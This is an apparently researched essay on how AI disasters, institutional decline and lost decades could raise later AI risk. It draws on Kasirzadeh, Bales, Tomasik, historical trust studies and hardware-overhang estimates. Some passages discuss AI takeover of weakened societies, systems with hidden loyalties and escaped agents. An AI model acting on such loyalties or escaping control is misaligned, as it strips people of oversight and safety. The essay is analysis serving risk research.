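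Expiry dates help with this, but legislators may renew emergency powers out of habit, as they have in the United States. Outside audits would be especially important for AI because a law can't protect anyone from a system's hidden loyalty if nobody looks for it. Auditors would need to examine how the government's own systems were trained and whose orders they follow. The audits in the 2026 White House accord apply only to companies.

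Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, no matter who gives the order, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable systems. Bostrom proposes a similar safeguard for surveillance, called "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it in practice. The safeguard would fail if one party controlled all the others, so a country with weak courts could not make surveillance safe just by adopting the software.

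A government could design these safeguards more carefully before a disaster than after one. Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned surveillance project started in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it took the place of a worse one that a government would otherwise rush to build in a crisis. But a later government could abuse the surveillance system that the calm-time project created. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to prepare inspections of large data centers in advance and leave out the monitoring of private life. Such inspections would offer little protection against someone with a dangerous model on a home computer, but they would be much easier to reverse if the government began to misuse them.

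## A series of smaller AI disruptions: how institutions lose the capacity to respond

An AI disaster might leave a government too powerful or too weak. If AI causes one moderate disruption after another, people may stop each system responsible but still have less money, trust and expertise for the next emergency. A disaster they could have recovered from ten years earlier might then overwhelm them.

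### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many less powerful AI systems cause smaller disruptions over the years. Each leaves society a little less resilient, until a further event, possibly a fairly modest one, causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

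She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imaginary world in 2040, where five kinds of harm have built up:

- **Manipulation:** fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** hackers use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer tell whether a message is genuine.
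- **Surveillance and loss of trust:** democracies as well as dictatorships monitor their citizens, who censor themselves.
- **Economic disruption:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
- **Loss of rights:** AI systems profile people unfairly, and nobody is clearly accountable.

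Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Failures spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A healthier society might recover from the same blackout. The earlier harms would therefore matter even if none came close to threatening civilization.

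### What crosses the threshold

Kasirzadeh explains the scenario with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance can start small, like an error in automated trading, and spread through connections, as when one failed power station overloads others. It can then grow through feedback. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with even more. Past some threshold, the corrections that normally contain a disturbance are no longer enough.

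In a simple model with invented numbers, unrepaired damage grows by 20% a month, because each failure causes others, and people can repair 10 units of damage a month. At 50 units, the growth cancels the repairs. People eventually repair everything if the damage starts below that threshold, but it keeps growing if it starts above. The threshold is the monthly repair capacity divided by the monthly growth rate.

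| Condition of society | Repairs per month | Growth per month | Threshold | Result of a 40-unit shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 20% | 50 | People repair it within nine months |
| Less able to make repairs | 6 | 20% | 30 | Damage doubles within nine months |
| Also more fragile | 6 | 30% | 20 | Damage doubles within five months |

Earlier harms lower the threshold by reducing repair capacity and by making failures spread faster. Unemployment can reduce the taxes that pay for repairs, and distrust can slow repairs if people ignore official instructions. Failures spread faster if more essential services depend on the same AI systems. Even if the threshold stays the same, unrepaired damage leaves less room for new damage. If a healthy society still had 15 units of damage to repair when the 40-unit shock came, the total of 55 would be over its threshold.

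This shows how a collapse could begin, but not why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread worldwide, but a much weaker reason to expect that the survivors would never rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats severe disruption as a weaker claim than permanent loss. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore supports a higher chance of collapse more than it supports a higher *u*, the chance of never recovering.

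### Bales's polycrisis

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar worry through a different argument. It concerns a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks the argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will do much more damage together than they would separately, and the total damage will be enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

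He claims only that this is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely, much as NASA examines how a mission could fail without predicting that it will. His assumptions are also fairly moderate: no single group dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has an insatiable goal such as making endless paperclips.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, for which Bales gives four reasons. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Constant emergencies could exhaust the people who deal with them, much as the peaks of Covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, and would then have less reason to fix the problems. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

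Bales considers several ways a series of smaller disruptions could end. A few people might gain permanent power, or competing groups might hand so many decisions to AI that nobody could change course. Collapse is another possible outcome, but not the main one. A weakened society would also be easier for an AI to take over. If AI systems already ran much of the economy and people could not agree on a response, even a less capable AI might succeed. This is a direct reason to think accumulated harms would raise *p₂*, the risk in developing advanced AI after a disaster.

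However, Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. He leaves aside the possibility that AI will improve cyber defence or make governments more capable, so we can't tell from his argument whether AI will weaken institutions on balance. He acknowledges that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation and make people more wary of an AI takeover. But he doubts that this would leave humanity better off overall, because a polycrisis would also reduce people's ability to act on the warning. This seriously limits how much we can hope for from warning shots, since a frightened government may want to inspect every AI laboratory but have nobody qualified to do it.

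### How to measure weaker institutions

"Weaker institutions" could mean almost anything unless researchers choose specific measures. Four are especially relevant:

| Needed for a response | Possible measures | Importance in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Survey answers about strangers and government; compliance with official instructions | People have to believe warnings and cooperate |
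| State capacity | Tax revenue; spare hospital beds; days needed to restore power | The government has to pay for and organize repairs |
| Technical staff | Unfilled posts and years of experience at agencies that oversee AI or power grids | Someone has to find the fault and shut the system down |
| International agreement | Time needed to conclude a treaty; number of major powers that join and comply | One country can't control AI development everywhere |

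These can move in different directions. A government may gain emergency powers and still lack the engineers to get the electricity working again.

The best evidence is about trust. According to *Attachment in the time of COVID-19*, countries where people trust strangers more have less corruption and greater willingness to pay taxes. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower death rates in places where surveys taken before the pandemic, from 2002 to 2018, had shown higher trust. Trust may have helped people cooperate, but these are correlations, and high-trust places may have other advantages.

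Disasters do not always reduce trust. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* found that trust in other people hardly changed during Covid-19, with a difference of 0.04 on a ten-point scale after adjusting the sample. But *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* found that Americans' trust in institutions fell. In Liberia, almost 45% of respondents said they had lost trust in the government during the Ebola epidemic, according to *The impact of the Ebola virus disease (EVD) epidemic on agricultural production*. Most of this evidence covers only a few years, but a long-run argument about AI depends on whether the losses last.

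### Trust after the 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. In *Epidemics and trust*, Aassve, Alfani and colleagues (2021) studied whether it also made the survivors less trusting. No one had surveyed trust at the time, so they used survey answers from the survivors' descendants.

The General Social Survey regularly asks Americans whether most people can be trusted. Parents pass some of their attitudes on to their children, so the answers of immigrants' descendants may reveal something about trust in the country their ancestors left. Aassve and colleagues separated people whose ancestors had probably emigrated by 1918 from those whose ancestors had probably done so later. After adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics, they estimated inherited trust for 18 countries of origin before and after the 1918 influenza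 pandemic. They then checked whether trust had fallen more in countries where more people had died of influenza.

Each additional death per thousand inhabitants in the 1918 flu pandemic was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of survivors' descendants who trusted others. In countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War, the fall was 2.2 points. Aassve and colleagues suggest that people there understood the pandemic better because their newspapers were free of wartime censorship. They found no sign that trust had already been falling faster in the worst-hit countries before 1918.

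But the main comparison has only 36 observations, two for each country, and the countries vary a lot. In their working paper, Aassve and colleagues estimate that trust fell from 56% to 42% among people of Norwegian descent but rose from 48% to 55% among those of Danish descent. The researchers also inferred migration dates from birth years, so the dates are uncertain. An American born in 1920 would count as the child of later migrants even if the parents had arrived in 1912. The result still held when they excluded people whose ancestors seemed to have arrived within 15 years of the cutoff.

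A harder problem is that the pandemic may have changed who emigrated. If trusting people were more likely to die or stay in their home country, later migrants would be less trusting even if no survivor's attitude had changed. Aassve and colleagues have no data to test this. They think the bias probably runs the other way, since other studies suggest that trusting people follow health advice more closely and so get infected less often.

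The study also measured trust in strangers, which is only one part of institutional strength. It found no effect on trust in the federal government, but the respondents were Americans judging their own government, so the result is weak evidence about institutions in their ancestors' countries. The study is decent evidence for the first half of the accumulative argument, that a great disaster can do lasting social damage. But nobody has shown from these data that the loss of trust made any country handle its next crisis worse.

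The lesson for AI may also depend on how well governments respond. Aassve and colleagues think trust fell largely because people saw their institutions fail, and they cite research suggesting that effective action against Ebola increased trust in the authorities. In Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu*, Alfani said that a strong response to Covid-19 could increase solidarity, though he called this "highly hypothetical".

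### Would institutions adapt instead?

People usually respond when something keeps going wrong, as OpenAI did during its September 2026 pause. If disruptions are small and are spread over many years, governments and companies should have many chances to learn.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and in others where humans gradually lose control, feedback only ever makes the danger worse. In these scenarios, people slide towards catastrophe without organizing much opposition, although many movements in history have changed how societies used technology. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, and says that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as harms accumulate. But she gives little reason why voters, unions or rival politicians would fail to act for so long.

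Resistance could still make matters worse. Jedlička gives the example of customers who wrongly believe their bank is about to fail and cause it to fail by all withdrawing their money. He expects public reactions to make the future less predictable, which weakens any forecast of steady decline but does not guarantee a good outcome.

A slow sequence also helps only if people notice it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that harm can build up through everyday use without any single event clearly breaking a rule. A gradual loss of trust may not prompt an investigation the way an escaped agent would. People may also be reluctant to stop the cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the harm from AI displacing workers is hard to prevent at its source because people want capable AI for its benefits.

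The time between disruptions also matters. In the simple model, a healthy society can repair a 30-unit shock within six months. If a second one arrives after four months, only about 9 units remain from the first, and people can repair both. If it arrives after one month, the damage totals 56 units and grows out of control. The objection is therefore strong when disruptions are rare but weakens as they become more frequent.

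### Evidence that would distinguish accumulation from adaptation

Comparing incidents of similar size would show more about whether harms are accumulating than counting incidents, because the count can rise simply because people are using AI more. If institutions are adapting, later incidents should do less damage and people should recover from them faster. If harms are accumulating, recovery should take longer each time, and trust, staffing and spare capacity should still be below their old levels when the next incident comes.

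Slower recovery could be a useful early warning. In the model, a society that can repair 10 units a month needs nine months to recover from a 40-unit shock. If its capacity falls to 8.5 units, it still recovers but needs 16 months. Kasirzadeh treats the search for such signals as an open problem, and nobody yet knows where the real threshold is.

Researchers could also test whether harms interact in the way Bales suggests. Suppose disinformation alone delays the repair of a power grid by one day and a staff shortage alone delays it by two. If cities with both problems typically take three extra days, the harms just add up, but if they take six, the harms are making each other worse. The cities compared would have to be similar in other respects, since poor cities may have more of every problem.

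The best evidence on trust would come from surveying the same people before and after each incident. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) did this in Switzerland around the 2009 influenza pandemic. Only 602 of the 2,400 people who were mailed the survey answered both times, and people who have lost faith in institutions may be the least likely to reply. The results could also be mixed if companies got better at containing their agents while public trust kept falling. The danger would then depend on whether the next disaster called mainly for technical repairs or for public cooperation.

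## The Black Death and the World Wars: do disasters worsen a society's values?

A disaster could change what people want, as well as weaken the institutions that help them get it. Survivors might care less about foreigners, minorities or animals, or be more willing to accept a dictator. Even if they later built advanced AI safely, they might use it to create a worse world than we would have.

A collapse could worsen society's values by forcing humanity to build a new civilization, whose values might differ from ours. A smaller disaster could leave civilization standing but make people harsher. Nearly all the historical evidence is about smaller disasters.

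### Would a second civilization be less liberal?

MacAskill thinks a second civilization, rebuilt after a disaster, would probably have worse values than ours. Today's world is unusually democratic and liberal by historical standards, and he expects that a rerun of history would produce less democracy at the same level of technology. If we owe our values partly to luck, a second civilization would probably be less lucky. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. MacAskill credits the worry to Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought.

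Suppose we could score how liberal a civilization is from 0 to 100. If ours scores 70 and the average civilization with our technology would score 50, we should expect a completely new one to score about 50. If the survivors passed on half of what makes us unusual, we should expect about 60.

The argument depends heavily on that average, which nobody can observe. Most past societies were much less liberal than ours, but they were also much poorer. Brian Tomasik's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) considers whether technological progress might require fairly peaceful and open societies. It cites Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that countries where a small group exploits everyone else can grow only while they are far behind the technological frontier. If that is right, any civilization able to build advanced AI would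 probably be fairly liberal, and the average might be 68 rather than 50.

But Tomasik also thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, because military competition forces societies to develop technology but not to hold elections. He cites China as a technologically advanced country that is not a democracy. A second civilization could also copy our technology from surviving books, so it might need less open debate to get as far as we have.

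MacAskill himself says the case isn't very strong. Others have disputed it, and he sees obvious reasons someone might be biased towards believing it. One is presumably that people tend to approve of the values they grew up with. A historian in a stable empire could have argued just as sincerely that a new civilization would probably lack the empire's piety and order.

Moorhouse also gives an argument that would work even if today's world were not especially liberal. Many global catastrophes are less likely under a world government, so the worlds that suffer them tend to be decentralized, and decentralized worlds are more likely to be liberal. In an example with 100 possible worlds, 50 are liberal and 50 authoritarian. Disaster strikes 20% of the liberal worlds and 10% of the authoritarian ones, destroying ten liberal civilizations and five authoritarian ones. If half of the 15 replacements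 are liberal, the number of liberal worlds falls from 50 to 47.5. Preventing the disasters would have preserved civilizations that were better than average.

This argument is neat, but the effect in the example is small. It is also of little use for a disaster next year, because we can already see how liberal the world is. It is more useful for disasters several decades away, when we don't know what kind of society they would strike. A decentralized world also need not be liberal. Ten rival dictatorships could easily start a catastrophic war, and few people would want to preserve the values of those dictatorships.

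### The plague pogroms and antisemitism 600 years later

The Black Death killed a third to a half of Europe's people between 1348 and 1350. Many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. The pope and the medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier rejected the accusation, but confessions that officials had extracted by torture helped it spread from town to town. In Basel, townspeople forced the council to swear to burn the city's Jews, and about 600 died in a wooden house built for the purpose on an island in the Rhine.

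Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), asked whether the German towns that did this were also more antisemitic in the 20th century. They found 325 towns that had Jewish communities in both periods and clear records from the plague years. In 235 of them, or 72%, people had attacked the Jews. They then compared the two groups of towns on several measures of antisemitism in the 1920s and 1930s:

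| Measure | Towns without a plague pogrom | Towns with a plague pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi share of the vote, May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Towns whose synagogue was attacked in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The differences in pogroms and Nazi votes stayed about the same size when Voigtländer and Voth adjusted for each town's population and its shares of Jews and Protestants. The differences also remained when they compared towns close to each other.

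If antisemitism really persisted in Germany for six centuries, it did so even though Jewish communities had largely disappeared by 1550 and did not return in large numbers until the 17th century. Voigtländer and Voth think parents taught their children to be antisemitic, perhaps with help from church sculptures and passion plays. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated the anniversary of a 1337 attack on its Jews every year until 1968. The link between medieval and later antisemitism was weaker in towns that traded over long distances or grew quickly after 1750, so contact with outsiders may have helped old hatreds fade.

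However, the study does not test whether the plague made people more antisemitic. Voigtländer and Voth use the pogroms as a sign of existing hatred. Massacres of German Jews dated back to the First Crusade in 1096. In their account, the plague made violence more likely everywhere, but violence broke out mainly where hatred was already strong. They treat Germany's defeat in the First World War as a similar shock. Antisemitic parties had become almost insignificant by 1914, but antisemitism then grew across the country as people blamed Jews for the defeat.

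A disaster might therefore bring out prejudices that had seemed to be dying, without creating new ones. This is still a serious danger. After an AI disaster, people might turn on immigrants from the country they blamed, or on a minority that false rumors had linked to it.

Persistence is also evidence against the idea that a collapse would produce a completely new set of values. If prejudices can survive for 600 years, perhaps a belief in equality or free speech can too. Survivors of a collapse would pass on some of our good values as well as our bad ones, so we should expect the next civilization to resemble ours more than one with randomly chosen values would.

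### Is the 600-year link real?

The study's most striking result rests on very few events. The 320 towns with data had only 20 pogroms in the 1920s, and all but one were in towns that had also had a plague pogrom. Attacks were therefore about seven times as common in those towns as in the other 88. If attacks had occurred in two more of those 88 towns, the ratio would have been only 2.4.

A more general problem is that neighboring towns tend to be alike. If antisemitism was common in one region in both periods for unrelated reasons, dozens of its towns would seem to confirm a link but would amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly 2019) replaced the historical data in 28 studies of this kind with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. For some historical variables that had seemed significant at the one-in-a-million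 level, more than a third of the random patterns explained the modern data better.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) showed how easily this can happen by generating two unrelated patterns for 250 imaginary towns. A standard test should find a significant link between such patterns about 5% of the time, but without a correction for location it found one in about 38% of simulations. Conley and Kelly then developed a correction and applied it to one leading result from each of 30 studies, and only two remained significant at the 5% level.

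The correction raised the pogrom study's p-value, the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were none, from 1.2% to 7%, so it narrowly missed the conventional 5% threshold. That was still one of the better results among the 30. Conley and Kelly say they are not trying to disprove any particular study, and that a link may exist even when the data can't establish it. The correction is a good reason to be less confident in Voigtländer and Voth's finding, but it doesn't show that medieval antisemitism disappeared.

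Guinnane and Hoffman (2022), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, make the more specific objection that the link with the 1928 Nazi vote depends on a few unusual towns. Of the 16 towns that fit the general pattern worst, 14 were in Bavaria, where Hitler began his career and the party had its strongest organization. The Nazis won an average of 8.8% of the vote in Bavarian districts that year and 2.3% elsewhere. When Guinnane and Hoffman gave less weight to extreme cases, they found that the medieval pogroms had little effect.

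Guinnane and Hoffman also found that towns with plague pogroms voted more for the liberal German Democratic Party in 1924. This is some evidence against the theory, because that party had strong Jewish support. Voigtländer and Voth published a reply in 2022, but Guinnane and Hoffman say it didn't answer most of their points.

Their own explanation is that pogroms depended on whether the authorities protected Jews. In Regensburg, the mayor, council and leading citizens joined to defend the Jewish community, which paid them taxes, and stopped a mob. Nuremberg's council had also promised to protect its Jews, but the city was in debt and the council let the massacre happen with the emperor's permission. Bavaria was politically fragmented in the 1340s, so any one ruler had less to gain from protecting Jews. It had a strong Nazi organization in the 1920s for unrelated reasons.

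If Guinnane and Hoffman are right, the plague is better evidence about institutions than about lasting values. Regensburg's leaders acted partly out of self-interest, but they still saved people from their neighbors. A government preparing for an AI disaster could similarly plan how to protect the groups people are most likely to blame.

### Does war make people more cooperative?

*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Michal Bauer and colleagues, 2016) reviews surveys and experiments on this question, including games in which people decide how much money to share. People who had been exposed to violence in war tended to cooperate more and participate more in their communities.

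But Bauer and colleagues found some indication that the gain was mainly in how people treated their own group. Someone who has lived through a war might be more generous to neighbors without becoming any kinder to foreigners. That would help a town rebuild its water supply, but stronger loyalty at home could increase the hostility between countries that makes an AI race dangerous.

Who caused a disaster may affect which group people feel they belong to. Tomasik mentions the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp became friendlier after they had to solve problems together. This somewhat supports the hope that countries would cooperate more after a disaster they blamed on a rogue AI rather than on each other.

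### Fascism after one war, human rights after the next

The two World Wars seem to have had opposite effects on societies' values. The first helped bring about fascism in Italy and Germany. After the second, governments founded the United Nations in 1945 and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a convention against genocide in 1948.

Neither war led to its outcome automatically. The Nazi Party won only 2.6% of the German vote in 1928, ten years after Germany's defeat, and did not do better until the Great Depression. Without the economic crisis, the resentment left by the war might never have brought Hitler to power. Governments also founded an international institution, the League of Nations, after the First World War, but it failed to prevent the Second.

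The better outcome after 1945 depended heavily on who won. Tomasik asks what would have happened if Hitler's atomic bomb project had succeeded before the American one. A victorious Germany would almost certainly not have signed a declaration of human rights, even if the war had been just as destructive. The winners did not all share liberal values, since the Soviet Union imposed dictatorships on much of eastern Europe.

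The Second World War also discredited an ideology, because people saw what it had led to. An AI disaster might similarly discredit the belief that countries must build AI as fast as possible, if people traced the disaster to careless racing.

Tomasik calls the benefit of such a warning shot "inoculation". He accepts the United Nations as a possible example but generally finds the opposite tendency stronger. He argues that wars usually lead to more wars, as the First World War led to the Second. Two wars are too few to settle this, but they do show that it would be a mistake to assume a disaster must change values in one particular direction.

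### Tomasik on the prospects for compromise

Worse values could do much of their harm by making compromise harder. Tomasik expects a cautious and cooperative world to build AI that respects many people's values, including the wish not to make powerless beings suffer. In a race, the winner might build whatever worked and ignore everyone else's wishes. He guesses that the future after a race could be worse by 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000%. This range is so wide that it mainly indicates how much might be at stake.

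Tomasik supports the argument with the history of nuclear weapons. The United States built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War in a project that employed over 130,000 people. The Cold War led several other countries to build their own, and conflicts with neighbors led India, Pakistan and Israel to do so too. War made governments willing to spend enormous sums and take risks, and it made them distrust foreign offers of cooperation. Since most catastrophes make war more likely, he expects them to make compromise over AI less likely.

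He adds that poor and frightened people have less energy to care about the suffering of others. This seems especially plausible when the others are easy to ignore, such as farm animals or any future AI systems that could feel pain. But he also notes that many of the people he knows who care most about suffering have been through severe trauma or depression. A disaster might make some people care less about suffering and others care more.

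In 2013 Tomasik thought the harmful effects probably outweighed the helpful ones, so even people who care only about reducing suffering might have reason to prevent catastrophes. But he considered the question unsettled and thought it more useful to promote cooperation directly. In a note added in July 2015, he wrote that he had become less hopeful about this case for prevention and no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AI.

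Tomasik's main reason was that some catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, have a significant chance of killing everyone relative to their chance of only causing chaos. He fears that a civilization that settles other planets would spread suffering on an enormous scale. He thinks extinction could prevent this, so the benefit of avoiding chaos no longer clearly justifies working to prevent such attacks.

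The change therefore concerns extinction more than the effects of survivable disasters. Most people want humanity to continue, so they would see the risk of extinction as another reason to prevent these catastrophes. They can still accept Tomasik's argument that a survivable disaster would make compromise harder. He wrote in 2013 that nobody should support catastrophes, even if they turned out to help, because so many other people care deeply about preventing them.

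### When bad values could become permanent

In the past, people could overcome bad values given enough time. Slavery was once common, and now every country bans it. Advanced AI might end this process if the people in charge used it to lock in their values. They could also settle questions that later generations would find hard to reopen, such as who owns the resources of space or whether AI systems have rights.

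Values therefore matter even if humanity avoids extinction. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 10%, making the surviving futures 5% worse would lower expected value by as much as raising the risk to 14.5%. Making them 5% better would bring an equally large gain.

MacAskill suspects that a major setback's effect on the quality of the future matters at least as much as its effect on existential risk, but he is unsure whether a setback would make the future better or worse. Values could matter enormously, but the evidence supports only a modest expectation that they would get worse.

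The timing of the disaster also matters. If it came five years before advanced AI, people might build the technology while still angry and afraid, with little time for the trade and migration that seem to have weakened old hatreds in Germany. If it came 200 years before, the bitterness could fade, but people would also have more time to develop values very different from ours.

History is most useful for understanding the earlier kind of damage, in a society that loses many people but keeps working. The Black Death killed a larger share of Europeans than almost any plausible AI disaster short of collapse, yet towns still had councils, courts and churches. The World Wars destroyed many cities, but survivors could get help from countries the fighting had spared. These cases are reasonable guides to how people might treat a scapegoat or a defeated enemy after an AI attack.

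The Black Death and the World Wars are much poorer guides to what would follow a worldwide collapse. No industrial civilization has ever had to start again, so we have no evidence of whether its successor would be democratic. Nor have people ever had to respond to mass killing by a machine that acted without human orders. Humans didn't cause the Black Death either, but many people still blamed other people for it.

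## A lost decade: a second attempt at advanced AI when the know-how survives

A disaster could stop AI development for about ten years without destroying the know-how. Suppose an AI attack wrecks many data centers, and governments respond by banning the training of new models. The scientific papers, most of the engineers and some of the chips survive. When the ban ends, humanity makes a second attempt at advanced AI, with risk p₂.

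The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks even a ten-year setback could force humanity to repeat much of the dangerous period it is now in. He was commenting on work by MacAskill that counts only setbacks of at least a hundred years, and he thinks shorter ones are probably more likely. He added that with a short setback, it matters exactly what is set back. A lost decade might end with much better chips but the safety researchers scattered, or with the researchers still at work but the chip factories destroyed.

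The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, too short for anyone to forget anything. *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, is a closer comparison to a lost decade. In it, the American and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Survivors of a disaster would have to improvise what that plan sets up in advance, but many of the arguments about the plan also apply to their situation.

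### Which knowledge would survive?

Many people know how to make AI more capable, and much of what they know is in published papers. One reader of MacAskill's work thought the most important algorithms would fit into a small book. Far fewer people know how to make AI safe. Much of what they know, such as which training methods worked and how to interpret a model's strange behavior, comes from experience. Most of these people would survive a ten-year halt, but many would need other jobs if a ban closed their laboratories.

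Cotton-Barratt argues that the important thing is how much safety knowledge people lose compared with capability knowledge. If they lost both equally, they would face roughly the same problem later. They would be worse off if they forgot how to control AI but remembered how to build it.

He then wondered whether keeping the capability knowledge might help after all. If a shortage of computing power held developers back, people who already knew how to build capable AI could do meaningful safety research early in the second attempt. Another commenter argued that people might rediscover safety and capability knowledge together, because some safety methods, such as reinforcement learning, closely resemble the methods that make AI capable. This is reassuring only if such methods would still work on a superintelligent AI, and nobody knows whether they would.

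The unequal loss is therefore most dangerous when developers can move quickly. Safety researchers could relearn a lot if developers needed another ten years to get back to the frontier, but not if they needed only a few weeks.

### Ten years of better hardware

A ban on training AI might not stop companies from making better chips. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* uses an imaginary five-year ban to explain the resulting worry, known as hardware overhang. When the ban ends, developers can immediately use far more computing power to train systems than before, and AI may improve extremely fast for a while.

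The overhang could be enormous after ten years. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would grow about a million-fold in a decade. But that trend reflects rising spending as well as better chips, and companies would probably spend less on hardware they were not allowed to train on. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses a lower rate for the deliberate delay in *AI 2040*, with total computing power growing about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or about 10,000-fold in all.

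Forethought combines this with an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, so the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about 14 hours.

The same rule gives very different results for other kinds of lost decade. The last three rows are illustrations:

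| Hardware during the ten years | Change in computing power | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | × 1,000,000 | Half an hour |
| Grows as Forethought assumes | × 10,000 | 14 hours |
| Doubles every two years | × 32 | One month |
| Stays the same | × 1 | One year |
| Factories destroyed, and one old chip in ten still works | × 0.1 | Five years |

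The rule surely fails at the top of the table, since some experiments would take longer than half an hour no matter how many chips developers had. But it shows that a disaster that destroyed chip factories would create a very different problem from a ban that left them running. With few chips, the second attempt would start slowly, giving people more time to notice that something was wrong.

The second attempt would still carry some risk even if chips were scarce. Researchers could keep finding more efficient algorithms, on paper or with small models, until a dangerous system needed much less hardware. Forethought expects this kind of software overhang to build up during a deliberate pause too. Whoever still had working chips would also have a large advantage.

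### Would AI really advance so suddenly?

AI Impacts looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and found none. This is some reason to doubt that AI would have one, although it must be rare for people to stop using a technology for years while its main ingredient gets much cheaper. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that stopped large training runs would later resume its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been. If it resumed the old rate, the lost decade would be little more than a delay.

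*Against argument from overhang risk* takes a recent shortage of chips as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sharp jump. A reader replies that if three generations of chips during a pause were each four times better than the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power afterwards. The reply is more convincing for a ten-year halt, because manufacturers would have plenty of time to end a shortage.

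A second attempt can be faster without being more dangerous. Gan separates the danger of using a risky system, which adds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a more capable one, which depends on how far capability advances. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are not his own estimates.

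Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if developers learn nothing about safety during it, because they have more computing power afterwards and spend less time at each dangerous level. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the risk rises, because people spend the year living with a more dangerous system. His formula for the early pause, extended to ten years, gives a fall in risk from 75% to about 62%.

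However, this result assumes that an advance in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, the rapid catch-up could add risk. That seems more likely for a very large overhang. If AI went from automating programming to surpassing every human expert within a day, nobody could study one system before the next arrived.

Some people conclude from the overhang argument that developers should advance AI as quickly as possible, so that the best systems always need most of the world's hardware and progress stays gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this because humanity is still too far from knowing how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. After a disaster, governments worried about an overhang could limit chip production instead.

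### Pressure to rebuild with AI

People would want AI most when they were rebuilding. If the disaster had killed many doctors and engineers, AI could do some of their work, and a ban might seem cruel to people waiting for treatment or electricity. Bostrom has argued that people who are badly off have less to lose and more to gain by gambling on superintelligence, and that the sick and the old are less able to wait for better odds. Survivors might therefore accept a risk they would have refused before the disaster.

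A ban would be easier to maintain if it let people keep using the AI they already had. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research but preserve access to current, beneficial applications. Preserving access would work less well if one of those applications had caused the disaster, since people might be afraid to turn it back on.

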